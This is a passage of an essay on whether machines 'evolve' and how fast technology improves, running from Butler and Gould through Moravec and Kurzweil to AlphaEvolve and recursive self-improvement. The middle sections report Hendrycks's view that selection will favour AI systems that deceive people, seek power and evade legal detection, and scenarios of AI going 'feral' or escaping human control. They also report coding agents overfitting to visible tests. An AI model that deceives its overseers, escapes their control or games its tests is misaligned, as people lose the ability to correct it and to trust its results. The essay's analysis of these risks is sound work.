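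Even a minor improvement could take a long time to arise and spread. European traders brought axes with a small, rounded back to North America in the seventeenth century. During the eighteenth, American blacksmiths gradually gave the axe a heavier, flatter back, which made it easier to swing accurately and allowed it to be used as a hammer. The change took at least a century. The historian George Basalla and others have found that modern artefacts also tend to evolve through many small changes, often in the wrong direction.

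Such tools can improve without much understanding. If an Inuit hunter copies his bow from the best bowyer in his community and his way of plaiting its sinew from the best hunter in the next one, the result may be better than any bow of the previous generation, although nobody has invented anything. In Fiji, taboos keep pregnant women from eating fish that often contain toxins, yet the women who observe these taboos give quite different reasons for them.

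If Boyd and colleagues are right, the speed of technological change owes less to foresight than the story of the brilliant inventor implies, and more to learning from many people. However, their examples come mostly from traditional societies, and an engineer who can calculate the forces in a bow before making it has advantages that traditional bowyers lacked. Boyd and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how well people generally understand the technologies they depend on.

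### Is technology a Darwinian process?

These similarities and differences contribute to a long dispute about whether one Darwinian theory can cover both organisms and technologies. Defenders of such a theory want to keep a general scheme in which variants arise, pass from one holder to another, and survive at different rates, without claiming that tools have genes. *Universal Darwinism and Human History* compares the scheme to the internal combustion engine, which works differently in a chainsaw and an aeroplane but is the same kind of machine.

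*Universal Selection Theory* takes a stronger position. It starts from the biologist Richard Dawkins's argument that repeated blind variation and selection is the only known process that could, even in principle, produce the complex adaptations life requires. It then extends this reasoning beyond biology. On such a view, foresight also depends on variation and selection. Designers can predict what will work only because they or others have tried many things that didn't, some of them only in thought.

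Gray, Greenhill and Ross defend the more modest view that descent with modification doesn't require memes. Dawkins had proposed that culture consists of memes, units that people copy much as cells copy genes. Critics often attack the whole Darwinian approach by attacking memes, but Gray and colleagues argue that researchers can use biologists' methods to study the ancestry of languages or tools without deciding what the cultural equivalent of a gene is. Wagner and Rosen (2014), in *Spaces of the possible*, list nine features shared by innovation in nature and technology. These include trial and error, horizontal transfer, similar innovations with independent origins, and bursts of change between long periods of stability.

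Critics reject the idea that variation and selection are separate in technology. The economist Edith Penrose objected in 1952 that firms innovate on purpose, whereas mutations are random. *Transition Processes in Technological Systems* also contrasts random genetic change with the intentional work of engineers, though it accepts the market as a counterpart to natural selection. Crafa adds that designers of programming languages often help decide which languages succeed. She also finds that a language lacks the variation among individuals that natural selection requires, because the computer rejects any program that departs from the official rules.

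A Darwinian account also explains nothing if it defines the fittest technologies as the ones that spread, because "the fittest spread" is then true by definition. Boyd and colleagues use the case of Pingelap, a Pacific island where a gene that severely damages eyesight became common, to show how biologists avoid this circularity. The gene spread because members of a chiefly family who carried it survived a typhoon in the 1700s, thanks to their social position. Biologists know what eyes are for, so they can tell that selection didn't favour the gene.

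A tool's usefulness also has to be judged independently of its popularity. The Inuit tied sinew to the backs of their bows instead of gluing it on, probably because the available glues failed in the cold and damp. That explains why the design was useful there. A phone's sales alone don't show that it was better than its rivals.

The rate-of-change argument doesn't depend on the defenders being right in this dispute. Guided variation and deliberate borrowing are among the critics' best reasons for saying that technology isn't Darwinian, and they are also among the main reasons it changes quickly. An account in which machines evolve as animals do, without foresight, therefore leaves out part of the explanation for how quickly they change.

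## Whether machines evolve or people improve them

People do most of the work that makes technology change quickly. But Penguin Random House's description of Dooling's book refers to machines that "are evolving much faster than we are", as if computers evolved by themselves the way orangutans do. If the speed comes from engineers' work, the rate-of-change argument compares how fast human genes change with how fast people improve machines.

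### "Computers do not breed"

Stephen Jay Gould raised an early version of this objection in The New York Review of Books in April 1982. He was reviewing *The Enchanted Loom* by the astronomer Robert Jastrow, who expected computers to match the human brain soon. Jastrow saw a steady trend towards intelligence in the history of life and thought machines would continue it. Gould denied that this trend existed and argued that, even if it did, it would prove nothing about computers. Biological evolution depends on physical descent, in which organisms reproduce with small errors and natural selection acts on the results. "Computers do not breed," he wrote, so any direction this process gives life doesn't carry over to industry.

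Gould thought it conceivable that a machine with enough circuits could match human insight, and he had seen how quickly computers improved. In a shop window on Fifth Avenue, he saw $10 calculators that were far better than the one he had bought for $400 ten years earlier. His objection applies to anyone who treats machines as the next stage of evolution, as Butler did when he made the lever their common ancestor. It doesn't affect Dooling's petaflop calculation, which uses no biology except an estimate of the brain's power.

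Scaruffi (2018), in *Intelligence is not Artificial*, denies that machines have evolved at all. "WE evolved it," he writes of the modern computer, and its development would stop if people died out tomorrow. He would use the word "evolve" only for machines that survive and build other machines without human help. He also rejects the popular remark that engineers took a few years to build a machine that recognises cats, while evolution took millions of years to produce an animal that can. He argues that the engineers' brains took those millions of years to evolve, and that the machine could not exist without those brains.

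That is a fair correction to the history, but it says little about how fast machines will improve next, since people can design better chips without evolving first. People can also build machines that outperform them, such as the chess programs that now beat every grandmaster. Scaruffi's point matters more for premise 5, that the technological rate will continue. If people supply all the improvement, the rate will continue only as long as enough of them do the work and somebody pays them.

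### The clover and the bee

Butler answered Gould's objection in *Erewhon*, 110 years before Gould made it. His philosopher argues that people could be part of the machines' reproductive system, as the bumblebee is part of red clover's. He grants that nobody will ever see two steam engines mate, with "the young ones playing about the door of the shed". But red clover cannot reproduce without the bee, he says, and nobody concludes that clover has no reproductive system.

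He then takes up a harder objection, that machines don't produce their own kind. No thimble ever made another thimble, for example, though a machine may make one. Butler's philosopher replies that a butterfly doesn't produce a butterfly either, only an egg that can become one, and that most ants and bees never breed at all. He adds that a steam engine is really "a city or society", because a different machine makes each of its parts. He admits that the parallel with animals is incomplete and will probably remain so.

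The clover shows that a species can reproduce even if it needs another species to help. But the bee only carries pollen. It doesn't revise the instructions for the next clover plant, which are in the seed, whereas engineers change the instructions for a steam engine, held in drawings and in people's heads, between one engine and the next. A farmer who chooses which maize to sow is closer to an engineer than a bee is, though the farmer still has to wait for a useful variant to appear.

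### Testing a refrigerator for evolution

In 1970 the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out general conditions for natural selection that don't mention genes or mating. Two philosophers, Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, restate them. Individuals must differ (variation), some kinds must survive and reproduce more than others (differential reproduction), and offspring must resemble their parents in the traits that affect success (heredity). Here is how three technologies meet them:

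| | Variation | Heredity | Differential reproduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refrigerator model | Models differ in size, price and power use | Next year's model reuses many of this year's drawings | Makers build more of the models that sell, and base new ones on them |
| Program, such as a web browser | Versions differ in features and faults | Programmers edit existing code | Users download some browsers and abandon others |
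| AI model | Models differ in skill and behaviour | Developers reuse designs, training data and sometimes the trained model itself | Developers and customers copy some models widely and retire others |

All three pass, as long as the individual is a design and not an object. The refrigerator in someone's kitchen has no descendants.

Hendrycks (2023) uses the browser as an example in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. Internet Explorer lost its users as the web changed around it, and Microsoft issued the last version in 2022. Its replacement, Edge, uses the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome, the rival that had displaced Internet Explorer. Browsers change a great deal, but they don't reproduce themselves. Computer viruses do copy themselves, without anyone's permission, but Boudry and Friederich classify most of them as only marginally Darwinian because nothing makes the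 copies differ.

Hendrycks argues that technologies don't need to reproduce for selection to act on them, because it is enough that each version resembles the one before. He relies on the Price equation, a general formula for how the average of a trait changes in a population. Like the breeder's equation with the makers' improvements added, it separates selection from redesign:

change in average = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w × Δz) / w̄

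Here z is the trait, w is how many successors a design has, w̄ is the average of w, and Δz is the difference in the trait between a design and its successors. The first term (a covariance) is the change due to designs with certain traits leaving more successors. The second (an average) is the change between each design and its successors.

Suppose two refrigerator models sell equally well, and one uses 200 kilowatt-hours a year and the other 300, for an average of 250 per refrigerator sold. The next year, the successor to the more efficient model takes 60% of sales. That alone would lower the average to 240. But engineers have also cut 20 kilowatt-hours from each design, so the average falls to 220. Selection accounts for 10 of the 30 kilowatt-hours saved, and redesign for the other 20.

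Meeting Lewontin's conditions therefore doesn't show that selection caused most of the change. In this example people were responsible for both parts, since customers did the selecting and engineers did the redesigning.

### Breeding and going feral

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks people will lose control of both parts. Companies and armies compete, so they will adopt whichever AI systems are most effective. A system that avoids getting caught breaking the law has more options than one that never breaks it. He expects this competition to favour systems that deceive people and seek power, even if nobody wants them to.

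He also restates the rate-of-change argument in biological terms, writing that evolution depends on the number of generations rather than the number of years, and that "millions or billions" of AI generations could pass in a human lifetime. In a lifetime of 80 years, a million generations would mean a new one every 42 minutes. OpenAI took nearly two and a half years to go from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and even a new model every month would produce only 960 generations in 80 years. Hendrycks's figure applies to a future in which AI systems copy and modify themselves, so it isn't evidence that they will.

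Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions, but they deny that this makes selfish systems likely. Dogs meet the conditions too, and many breeds are gentle and obedient because people decided which dogs had puppies. People still decide which AI models have successors, and GPT-5 did not arise from GPT-4 through competition in the wild. They add that domesticated systems can still be dangerous, because people also breed fighting dogs and could build AI weapons. They share Hendrycks's fear in one case, where AI systems "go feral" and begin to copy themselves without supervision.

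They also point out that an AI system could escape human control without evolving blindly. If it planned its own improvements, its foresight would guide the process instead of human foresight. Scaruffi's claim that people improve the machines would then be false, but the machines would still not be evolving as animals do.

A paper by Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry makes a similar distinction, between AI that people breed and AI that evolves in an open ecosystem. They claim that some current methods are moving towards the second kind. Their example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that rewrites its own code and keeps the versions that do well on coding tests. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry replies that people chose those tests. He contrasts the program with Tierra, a simulated world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing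 time. Nobody sets a test in Tierra, and parasites and arms races have appeared among its programs.

Müller and his co-authors also doubt that dogs and crops are a reassuring precedent. Breeders select for fur colour or the taste of milk, which don't affect whether people can control the animal, but developers select AI for cognitive ability, which does. Boudry answers that chess computers became far better than grandmasters without becoming harder to control. That is weak evidence about more general systems because, as Boudry and Friederich write, a chess program has no conception of what it is or how it came to be.

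### One individual instead of two

The evolutionary biologists Rainey and Hochberg (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, raise the possibility that humans and AI could come to function as a single unit on which selection acts. Humans and machines would then no longer be in competition. Their precedent, according to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence*, is the merger of two microbes that produced the complex cells of all animals and plants.

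The Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* describes a later article in which Rainey argues that the new component does not have to start as a separate organism. A lineage can produce it, as people have produced AI, and then incorporate it.

For this to happen, combinations of humans and AI would have to vary, reproduce and pass on their organisation, which are roughly Lewontin's conditions applied to the pair. A person and the chatbot they use don't meet these conditions, because the person's children don't inherit the partnership. If such pairs did form, asking whether the AI had overtaken the human would make no more sense than asking whether a cell's nucleus had overtaken the cell. Butler's second article reached a similar conclusion by treating machines as limbs. But if the pair reproduced only when its human half did, selection on it would be as slow as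 selection on people.

### Evolving software on purpose

Programmers have tried since the 1950s to make software evolve. An evolutionary algorithm generates many candidate solutions, scores them, discards the worst, and makes altered copies of the rest. No engineer redesigns the candidates, so the method is a good test of how much variation and selection can do without an engineer in that step.

Yampolskiy (2018), in *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?*, found no case in which evolution had produced non-trivial software from scratch without human help. He defined a non-trivial program as one that would take an experienced programmer at least an hour to write. Evolutionary algorithms had produced useful results, including two patentable inventions after a run of nearly 29 days on a thousand-node computer, but he classed all such successes as optimisation rather than autonomous programming.

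In his most striking example, a system needed 5,700 generations to evolve a program that printed "hi" followed by some stray characters, and 6,057,200 to evolve one that printed "I love all humans". Yampolskiy chose this system partly because it was extreme, and its creators' paper had not been peer reviewed. Still, it shows why a count of generations, like the one Hendrycks gives, is a poor guide to how much will evolve. Yampolskiy considered several explanations for the general failure, including poor algorithms and environments that were too simple, and concluded that the search required more computation than anyone had.

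In 2025 Google DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve, which uses a large language model to mutate programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that the system keeps a population of programs and gives some of the best to the model, which writes altered versions. An evaluator, usually supplied by the user, scores them. Because the model has learned from a very large amount of existing code, its changes are far from random. In the Price equation, this restores the engineer's contribution to the second term.

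AlphaEvolve's results go well beyond printing "hi". *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists uses in scheduling work in data centres, designing circuits and speeding up matrix multiplication, the main operation in running AI models. But AlphaEvolve does not meet Yampolskiy's test, because it begins with an existing program and depends on people to define success. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would guide it to valid solutions.

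*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examines what such systems change. It covers 121 runs, each with 100 rounds, of four similar systems on 16 problems in mathematics and programming. The systems most often adjusted a number in an existing program. Changes to a program's structure or efficiency were less common but more likely to raise the score.

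About 30% of the lines of code that the systems added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier. The programs changed much more than they progressed, like the finch beaks that lengthen in dry years and shorten in wet ones. The best program at the end of a run was typically only four to six steps from the starting program, and most of the other rounds went into dead-end branches.

High scores did not always mean better programs either. On the programming problems, Pelleriti and colleagues rescored the winning programs with tests that the systems had not seen. Two of the four systems overfit on at least 30% of the problems, meaning that their programs had adapted to the visible test rather than to the problem. On one problem, two systems both improved on the visible test, but on the hidden test one gained 1,606 rating points and the other lost 1,610.

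### AI in AI research

Evolutionary search automates one step of improvement, but AI companies now use their models throughout the research that produces the next models. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude was writing most of the company's code. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* and The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* give different figures for the share. People still had to review the code, and that review had become the bottleneck.

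Both outlets mention Amdahl's law, which describes what happens when only part of a process gets faster. If a fraction f of the work becomes s times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it ten times as fast, the research as a whole becomes only 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would at most double its speed.

According to The Decoder, Anthropic described three possible futures. Progress may stall, AI may keep making research more efficient while people still set the direction, or AI may take over its own improvement entirely. The company placed itself on the second path, where people would still be improving the machines, but 100 of them might do the work of 10,000 or more.

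Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI's contribution would be large enough for progress to keep accelerating without more researchers or more computers. Their model tracks algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less computing power to train a model of a given ability. Better algorithms affect further progress in two ways. They change how hard the next improvement is to find, and they produce more capable AI, which helps with the search. The total effect is

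E = a + b × c

where a is the direct effect of existing algorithms on new improvements, b is the effect of AI capability on new improvements, and c is the effect of better algorithms on AI capability. Each is an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%.

Progress accelerates by itself only if E is greater than 1. If E is 0.7, doubling algorithmic efficiency makes the yearly improvement only 1.6 times as large (2^0.7), so the percentage growth rate falls by about a fifth. If E is 1.2, the yearly improvement becomes 2.3 times as large, and the growth rate rises by about 15%. In traditional industries from farming to semiconductors, the direct effect has been well below 1, because good ideas become harder to find.

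Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI would pass the threshold if each additional point on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index raised research productivity by at least 15%. Using engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. They call this calculation rough and say the figure has been rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon. But b could fall if AI systems lack the judgement to choose promising experiments, or if laboratories run short of computers to test their ideas.

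*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) likewise treats the whole research system, rather than a single AI, as what improves itself. This system resembles the city described by Butler's philosopher, in which different machines make different parts. It includes the work of evaluating, training and deploying each new model, and the paper allows for a delay before a better model makes research more productive.

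Even if AI passed the threshold that Cunningham and colleagues describe, people might still be doing essential work. The threshold assumes a constant amount of human labour rather than none, so progress could accelerate without additional labour and still end if the researchers stopped working.

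## What counts as progress

Premise 4 of the rate-of-change argument treats movement along the common scale as progress in ability, so whatever moves fastest ends up ahead. Biologists have argued since Darwin's time about whether evolution has a direction. Engineers can judge progress more easily, but they still need to know what a machine is for before they can call it better than another.

### Fitness and the orangutan

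Fitness is expected reproductive success in a given environment. White fur helps a hare in snow but endangers it on bare ground, so whether white hares are fitter depends on where they live. An orangutan's long arms and grasping feet serve it better in the treetops of Borneo than a human body would. Natural selection can also remove abilities. Fish that settle in dark caves often lose their eyes over many generations, and the blind fish do well there.

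Evolution has no built-in scale on which an orangutan is behind a human. Humans rank higher on brain size and skill at puzzles, but whoever does the ranking chooses the scale.

### Jastrow's ladder and Gould's bush

Robert Jastrow thought the history of life provided the scale for measuring progress. He expected machines to continue its "seemingly inexorable trend toward greater intelligence in the higher animals". In The New York Review of Books, Gould argued that no such trend existed.

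Gould pointed out that most multicellular creatures are insects, and that their long success has not made them steadily cleverer. Life consisted of bacteria and blue-green algae for five-sixths of its history, and they looked much the same at the end of that period as at the beginning. Jastrow called this period "some three billion years of invisible progress". Gould described life as a bush with millions of branches, on which the paths to aardvarks, anchovies and artichokes are just as long as the path to humans.

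Jastrow had also written that the monkey's evolution was complete 30 million years ago, while the ape's continued. Gould replied that there are more than a hundred species of monkey and only five or so of ape, and he called the apes "a dying afterthought" with one peculiarly capable descendant. The small talapoin monkey has a larger brain relative to its body than any ape. Gould saw evolution as a branching bush, with the orangutan in a dwindling group, rather than as Jastrow's ladder, on which the orangutan stands just below us.

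Gould accepted that our ancestors were once fish of limited intelligence, but he denied that the path from fish to people was steady or predictable. That is enough to defeat Jastrow's forecast, which projects a steady trend. It is a much weaker objection to the narrower claim that people can do certain things other animals can't, and that machines will do those things better.

### How the maximum can rise without a push

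Jastrow said that animals tend to get bigger because size protects them from attack. Gould answered with a study of fossil clams, in which one-sixth of the lineages grew and the rest stayed the same size. He added that random change could explain the size increases in the fossil record if the ancestors were small, because a small animal has more room to evolve a larger size than a smaller one.

In his 1996 book *Full House*, Gould applied this reasoning to complexity. Life began about as simple as it could be, so lineages that changed at random could hardly become simpler, but a few became much more complex. In a simple model of this process, a million lineages start at the lowest level of complexity. In each period every lineage moves one level up or down with equal probability, except that those at the bottom can only move up. After 100 periods the average lineage is about 8 levels up,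 and the most complex is nearly 50. After 400 periods the figures are about 16 and nearly 100. The maximum keeps rising although nothing favours complexity, and most lineages stay near the bottom, as bacteria have.

The maximum also rises more and more slowly, since each doubling takes four times as long as the one before. If Gould was right, the history of life gives no reason to expect the rise to accelerate.

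In his 1997 review of *Full House*, Richard Dawkins agreed that evolution doesn't aim at humans, but he thought Gould's definition made progress too easy to dismiss. If progress means that a lineage becomes better equipped for its way of life, arms races produce it. Faster cheetahs favour faster gazelles, which favour still faster cheetahs. Both lineages accumulate features that work together, such as long legs and large lungs, and an engineer could confirm that the later animals run better.

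Cheetahs' gains in running speed are real and cumulative, and random spread doesn't explain them. But they are gains only in running. The faster cheetahs may catch no more gazelles than their ancestors did, because the gazelles have improved too, and neither animal has moved any closer to being human.

The palaeobiologist Daniel McShea proposed several tests to distinguish random spread from a push towards complexity:

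- Look at the simplest members of a group. A push on every lineage should raise the minimum, while random spread leaves it where it was.
- Compare descendants with their ancestors, well away from the lower limit. Random spread should give about as many decreases as increases.
- Look at a subgroup that is far from the lower limit. If it too has a long tail of unusually complex members, a push is likely.

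Life as a whole shows no push toward complexity on the first test, since bacteria still exist. McShea applied the second test to the backbones of mammals, measuring how much the vertebrae in one animal differ from each other, and found no general tendency for descendants to be more complex. This doesn't rule out a trend in brains, because selection could favour larger brains in some lineages without affecting the vertebrae.

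*Increasing Evolvability Considered as a Large-Scale Trend in Evolution* (Peter Turney, 1999) lists the eight possible large-scale trends in evolution that McShea reviewed in 1998. They include size, complexity, adaptedness and how intensively organisms use energy, but not intelligence.

### Better for what?

Progress is easier to define in technology than in biology because people set goals for their machines. If two refrigerators keep the same food equally cold, the one that uses less electricity is more efficient. But it may be noisier or break sooner, and then which refrigerator is better depends on how much the buyer cares about noise and repairs. A performance trend avoids this problem by tracking only one property.

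Progress in computers is usually measured by how much calculation a dollar buys. The virtual-reality pioneer Jaron Lanier (2000), in *One Half a Manifesto*, objected that this progress doesn't carry over to what people do with their computers. He once had a laptop that took about an hour to index its files for searching. Ten years later he had a far faster laptop with far more storage, and the same job took all night.

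Part of Lanier's explanation is that, for many tasks, doubling the size of the problem more than doubles the work. If the work grows as the square of the number of files, a computer that is 10 times faster but has 10 times as many files must do 100 times as much work, so the task takes 10 times as long. He added that large programs accumulate old code that programmers can't easily replace, and that the parts of a computer improve at different rates, so the slowest part holds up the others. He joked about a "reverse Moore's Law" in which software becomes slower as processors become faster.

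Lanier admitted that he was being a little unfair, since speech recognition and translation had improved. His pessimism about software now looks mistaken in AI, where better algorithms explain a good part of the fall in prices that Gundlach and colleagues found. But they found that fall by measuring what the software achieves, and would have missed it if they had measured chip speed instead.

He also doubted that people could judge the intelligence of machines reliably. He argued that if a computer passes for a person in conversation, the computer may have become cleverer or the person may have lowered their standards. His example was Americans who borrow money they don't need because credit-rating programs reward it, and so act foolishly to make the software seem wise. His argument is a good reason to distrust tests that depend on a judge's impression, though it has less force against a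 test with fixed answers.

### Moravec's animals

The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) tried to put brains and computers on one scale by asking how much computing it would take to imitate a brain. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, he began with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understood it well and robot vision programs did a similar job. His estimate has four steps:

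1. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement in an image.
2. The retina makes about a million such detections in each image, which would take a computer 100 million instructions.
3. It processes about ten images a second, so matching it takes a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second).
4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes about 100 million MIPS.

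The last step assumes that a cubic millimetre of nerve tissue does the same amount of computing everywhere in the brain. Moravec also assumed very efficient programs that imitate groups of about a thousand neurons at once. His total allows only 1,000 instructions per second per neuron, which he thought was probably too few to simulate one.

Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had specialised chips that did the work of a 3-million-MIPS general-purpose computer. That is a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for a brain, and he found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. The check is weak because Moravec had no separate measurement of that fraction, and a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

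In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) counted connections between neurons instead. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 20 million billion calculations per second. That is 200 times Moravec's figure, although a calculation in a connection is not quite the same as a computer instruction.

With a rate of exchange between nerve tissue and MIPS, Moravec could match machines to animals. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), he compared a series of experimental robots with living things:

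| Robot | Moravec's comparison |
|---|---|
| Grey Walter's light-seeking "tortoises", about 1950 | bacteria |
| The Johns Hopkins "Beast", which found wall sockets and recharged itself, early 1960s | *Paramecium*, a single-celled hunter of bacteria |
| The Stanford Cart, which took five hours to cover 30 metres, 1980 | slug |
| Robots that mapped corridors, with 10 MIPS, early 1990s | the tiniest fish or a middling insect |
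| Robots that built three-dimensional maps, with 1,000 MIPS, 2000 | guppy |

Some of these comparisons use behaviour and others use processing power, and the two methods don't always give the same result. Moravec rated Navlab, a van that could follow roads, as roughly equal to a housefly in processing power. But their abilities differed, since a housefly can land on a ceiling and find a mate, which the van couldn't do, and can't follow a road.

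The ranking also depends on the task. Moravec put human ability at step-by-step calculation below a millionth of a MIPS. By that measure, computers had passed people by the 1950s, when they did the work of thousands of clerks. But personal computers in 1999 were still a million times too weak to imitate a whole brain, by his estimate. He expected robots to gain the remaining abilities in roughly the order that animals had, from lizard to mouse to monkey. Language models have since learned to write programs and answer difficult science questions without first gaining the abilities of a lizard.

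### Ten million times faster

Moravec also compared the growth of nervous systems with the growth of computer memory, counting neurons on one side and bits on the other:

| Neurons or bits | Nervous systems | Large computers |
|---|---|---|
| a few hundred | 570 million years ago | 1940 |
| 100,000 | 470 million years ago | 1955 |
| a few million | 370 million years ago | 1965 |
| several billion | soon after 65 million years ago | 1995 |
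| 20 billion or more | 30 million years ago | 2000 |

From the top row to the bottom, nervous systems took 540 million years and computers took 60 years, a ratio of 9 million to one. Moravec rounded this up and wrote that we seem to be "re-evolving mind" at ten million times the original speed. The comparison satisfies Gingerich's rule, since nervous systems and computers change by about the same amount.

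The table still compares neurons with bits. Moravec said that the alignment was arbitrary and could be shifted without affecting the relative speeds. In 1998 he had estimated the brain's memory at one byte for each of its 100 trillion synapses, the junctions between neurons. That is 8,000 times as many bits as the brain has neurons, so the alignment might have to shift by that factor. The table can therefore show how fast each side grew, but not when a computer's memory will match a brain's.

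Moravec meant to follow the largest nervous systems of each period but did so inconsistently. He credits dinosaurs with several billion neurons long before the early primates in the fourth row reached that number. The table switches to our own ancestors at that point, favoring a single evolutionary lineage as Gould had complained Jastrow did.

In other respects Moravec was closer to Gould. He wrote that new designs are as likely to be simpler as more complex, and that the maximum complexity rises because simple forms already fill the low end of the range, while the high end is open. He thought this was true of both organisms and products.

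### Kurzweil's single curve

Kurzweil went further and treated the two histories as one process. According to his law of accelerating returns, each stage of evolution produces better methods, which make the next stage arrive sooner. Cells took billions of years to appear and develop. DNA then gave evolution a way to record its results, and the major changes of the Cambrian period took only tens of millions of years. A species with rational thought and opposable thumbs later moved the process from biology to technology, where major changes now take a few years.

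Kurzweil argues that "order" increases along this path, and he defines order as how well information fits a purpose. In biological evolution, he says, that purpose is survival. But people build computers for other purposes, and a bacterium survives as well as anything. By this definition, cells and computers have different scales of order, so a single curve can't show progress on both.

For computers alone he has proper measurements. He plotted the calculations per second that $1,000 would buy for 49 machines of the twentieth century. The figure doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. His explanation is a small model. Let V be computing power per dollar and W be knowledge about building computers, with a and b as constants:

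V = aW and dW/dt = bV, so dW/dt = abW

The model assumes that each doubling of knowledge doubles the yearly addition to it, so knowledge grows exponentially. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, and knowledge grows faster when people spend more, then the growth rate of knowledge rises. The doubling assumption corresponds to the borderline case where E equals 1 in the model of Cunningham and colleagues, who set out to estimate whether E is that high.

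Calculations per dollar can't measure the evolution of cells, so Kurzweil used the time between milestones to extend the curve back to the origin of life.

### How the milestone plot works

One of his plots uses a list by Theodore Modis, a physicist turned forecaster. Modis (2002), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, combined 13 sets of milestones from various scientific sources and assumed that the resulting turning points were all equally important. Andrey Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, reprints the final list of 27. For each milestone, Kurzweil's plot shows how long ago it happened on the horizontal axis and how long it took until the next one on the vertical axis. Six entries from the list give these values:

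| Milestone | Years ago | Years until the next milestone | Wait as a share of age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life on Earth | 4 billion | 2 billion | 50% |
| First orangutan | 16.5 million | 11.4 million | 69% |
| First stone tools | 2.2 million | 1.6 million | 75% |
| Agriculture | 11,000 | 6,100 | 55% |
| Industrial revolution | 225 | 125 | 56% |
| Radio, cars and aeroplanes | 100 | 50 | 50% |

Both axes are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the number of years by ten. The wait is always roughly the same share of the age, which gives a straight line on these axes.

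The orangutan appears on Dooling's list of milestones leading to the Internet because the list was chosen in hindsight. Every later entry belongs to the human line, and someone more interested in orchids or ants would have chosen different events for the past 16 million years.

The blog post *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006) shows that the line can appear regardless of what happened in history. People care less about events the further back they lie, so a list from the first cells to the present tends to include a few events for each power of ten in age. Suppose it has one event from 10,000 years ago, one from 1,000, one from 100 and one from 10. The waits between them are 9,000, 900 and 90 years. If each event's age is a fixed multiple of the next event's age, the wait is proportional to the age, and the logarithmic plot is a straight line.

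In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber makes his own list of events, in which each interval is half as long as the last and the sequence converges around 2040. He advises readers to be skeptical of it, since he was born in 1963 and would like to be alive for the convergence. He says a historian in 1525 could have made a similar list from Western printing in about 1444, the European discovery of America 48 years later and the Reformation 24 years after that. Those intervals converge in 1540. Schmidhuber suspects that people and societies may give the same amount of memory to each doubling of the distance into the past.

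Recent periods have also left better records, as Turney points out, so lists can include more of their innovations. The time-interval effect distorts measured rates of evolution in a similar direction.

Kurzweil anticipated the complaint that he had picked the events himself, and plotted lists from 15 other sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. Schmidhuber replied that the compilers of those lists were all contemporaries and presumably shared the same bias. Kurzweil also made a milestone chart called *Countdown to Singularity*. Its notes, on the website for his 2005 book, cite scientific papers on matters such as the earliest traces of life. Such papers can improve the dates, but they don't remove the bias in choosing which events to include.

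Korotayev offers the best evidence that the pattern is real. He found that Modis's list fits the formula

milestones per year = 2.054 / (2029 − year)

almost perfectly. This is a hyperbola and not, as Kurzweil thought, an exponential curve. An exponential curve never becomes infinite, while this one does in 2029. The Russian physicist Alexander Panov had compiled a list of 20 turning points without using any of Modis's sources. For most of the time between the Cambrian and modern humans, the two lists hardly match, yet Panov's gives nearly the same formula, with 1.886 on top and infinity in 2027. Korotayev takes this as a sign of a genuine law.

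If two people choose largely different events and get the same spacing, the agreement may instead come from how people make lists. The formula fits this explanation, because it implies that each wait between milestones is about half the time remaining before 2029. Anyone who added a milestone each time the remaining time halved would get the same formula, with a 2 in the numerator. The excellent fit is also less impressive than it sounds, because on a scale that runs from a few years to billions, a point that is wrong by a factor of two still looks close to the line.

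A trend that really is hyperbolic can also end. Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues showed in 1960 that world population had followed a hyperbola for nearly two thousand years, and that the curve would reach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population kept to the curve until the early 1970s and then fell below it. Korotayev himself expects the milestones to fall behind their curve too, and reads the late 2020s as the point after which change begins to slow.

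### A new invention every week

Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005) tests the milestone plot by taking it literally. The article largely agrees with Kurzweil about AI but points out that the plot stops about 30 years before the article was written. It extends the line to the previous month and finds that world-changing inventions should by then have been arriving about once a week.

Kurzweil replied by email that nobody can validly extend a plot with two logarithmic axes, because a logarithmic time axis that counts back from the present can't go into the future. The plot shows only that change accelerated in the past. A forecast needs an ordinary time axis and an argument that the trend won't level off. He said he had supplied both elsewhere, with data on how quickly people adopted telephones and television and an analysis of the physical limits of computing.

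The reply is correct, but it leaves the argument with much less evidence. Without the milestone plot, the evidence for continued acceleration comes from technologies of roughly the past century and no longer includes biological milestones such as the appearance of cells and orangutans.

### Has the peak already passed?
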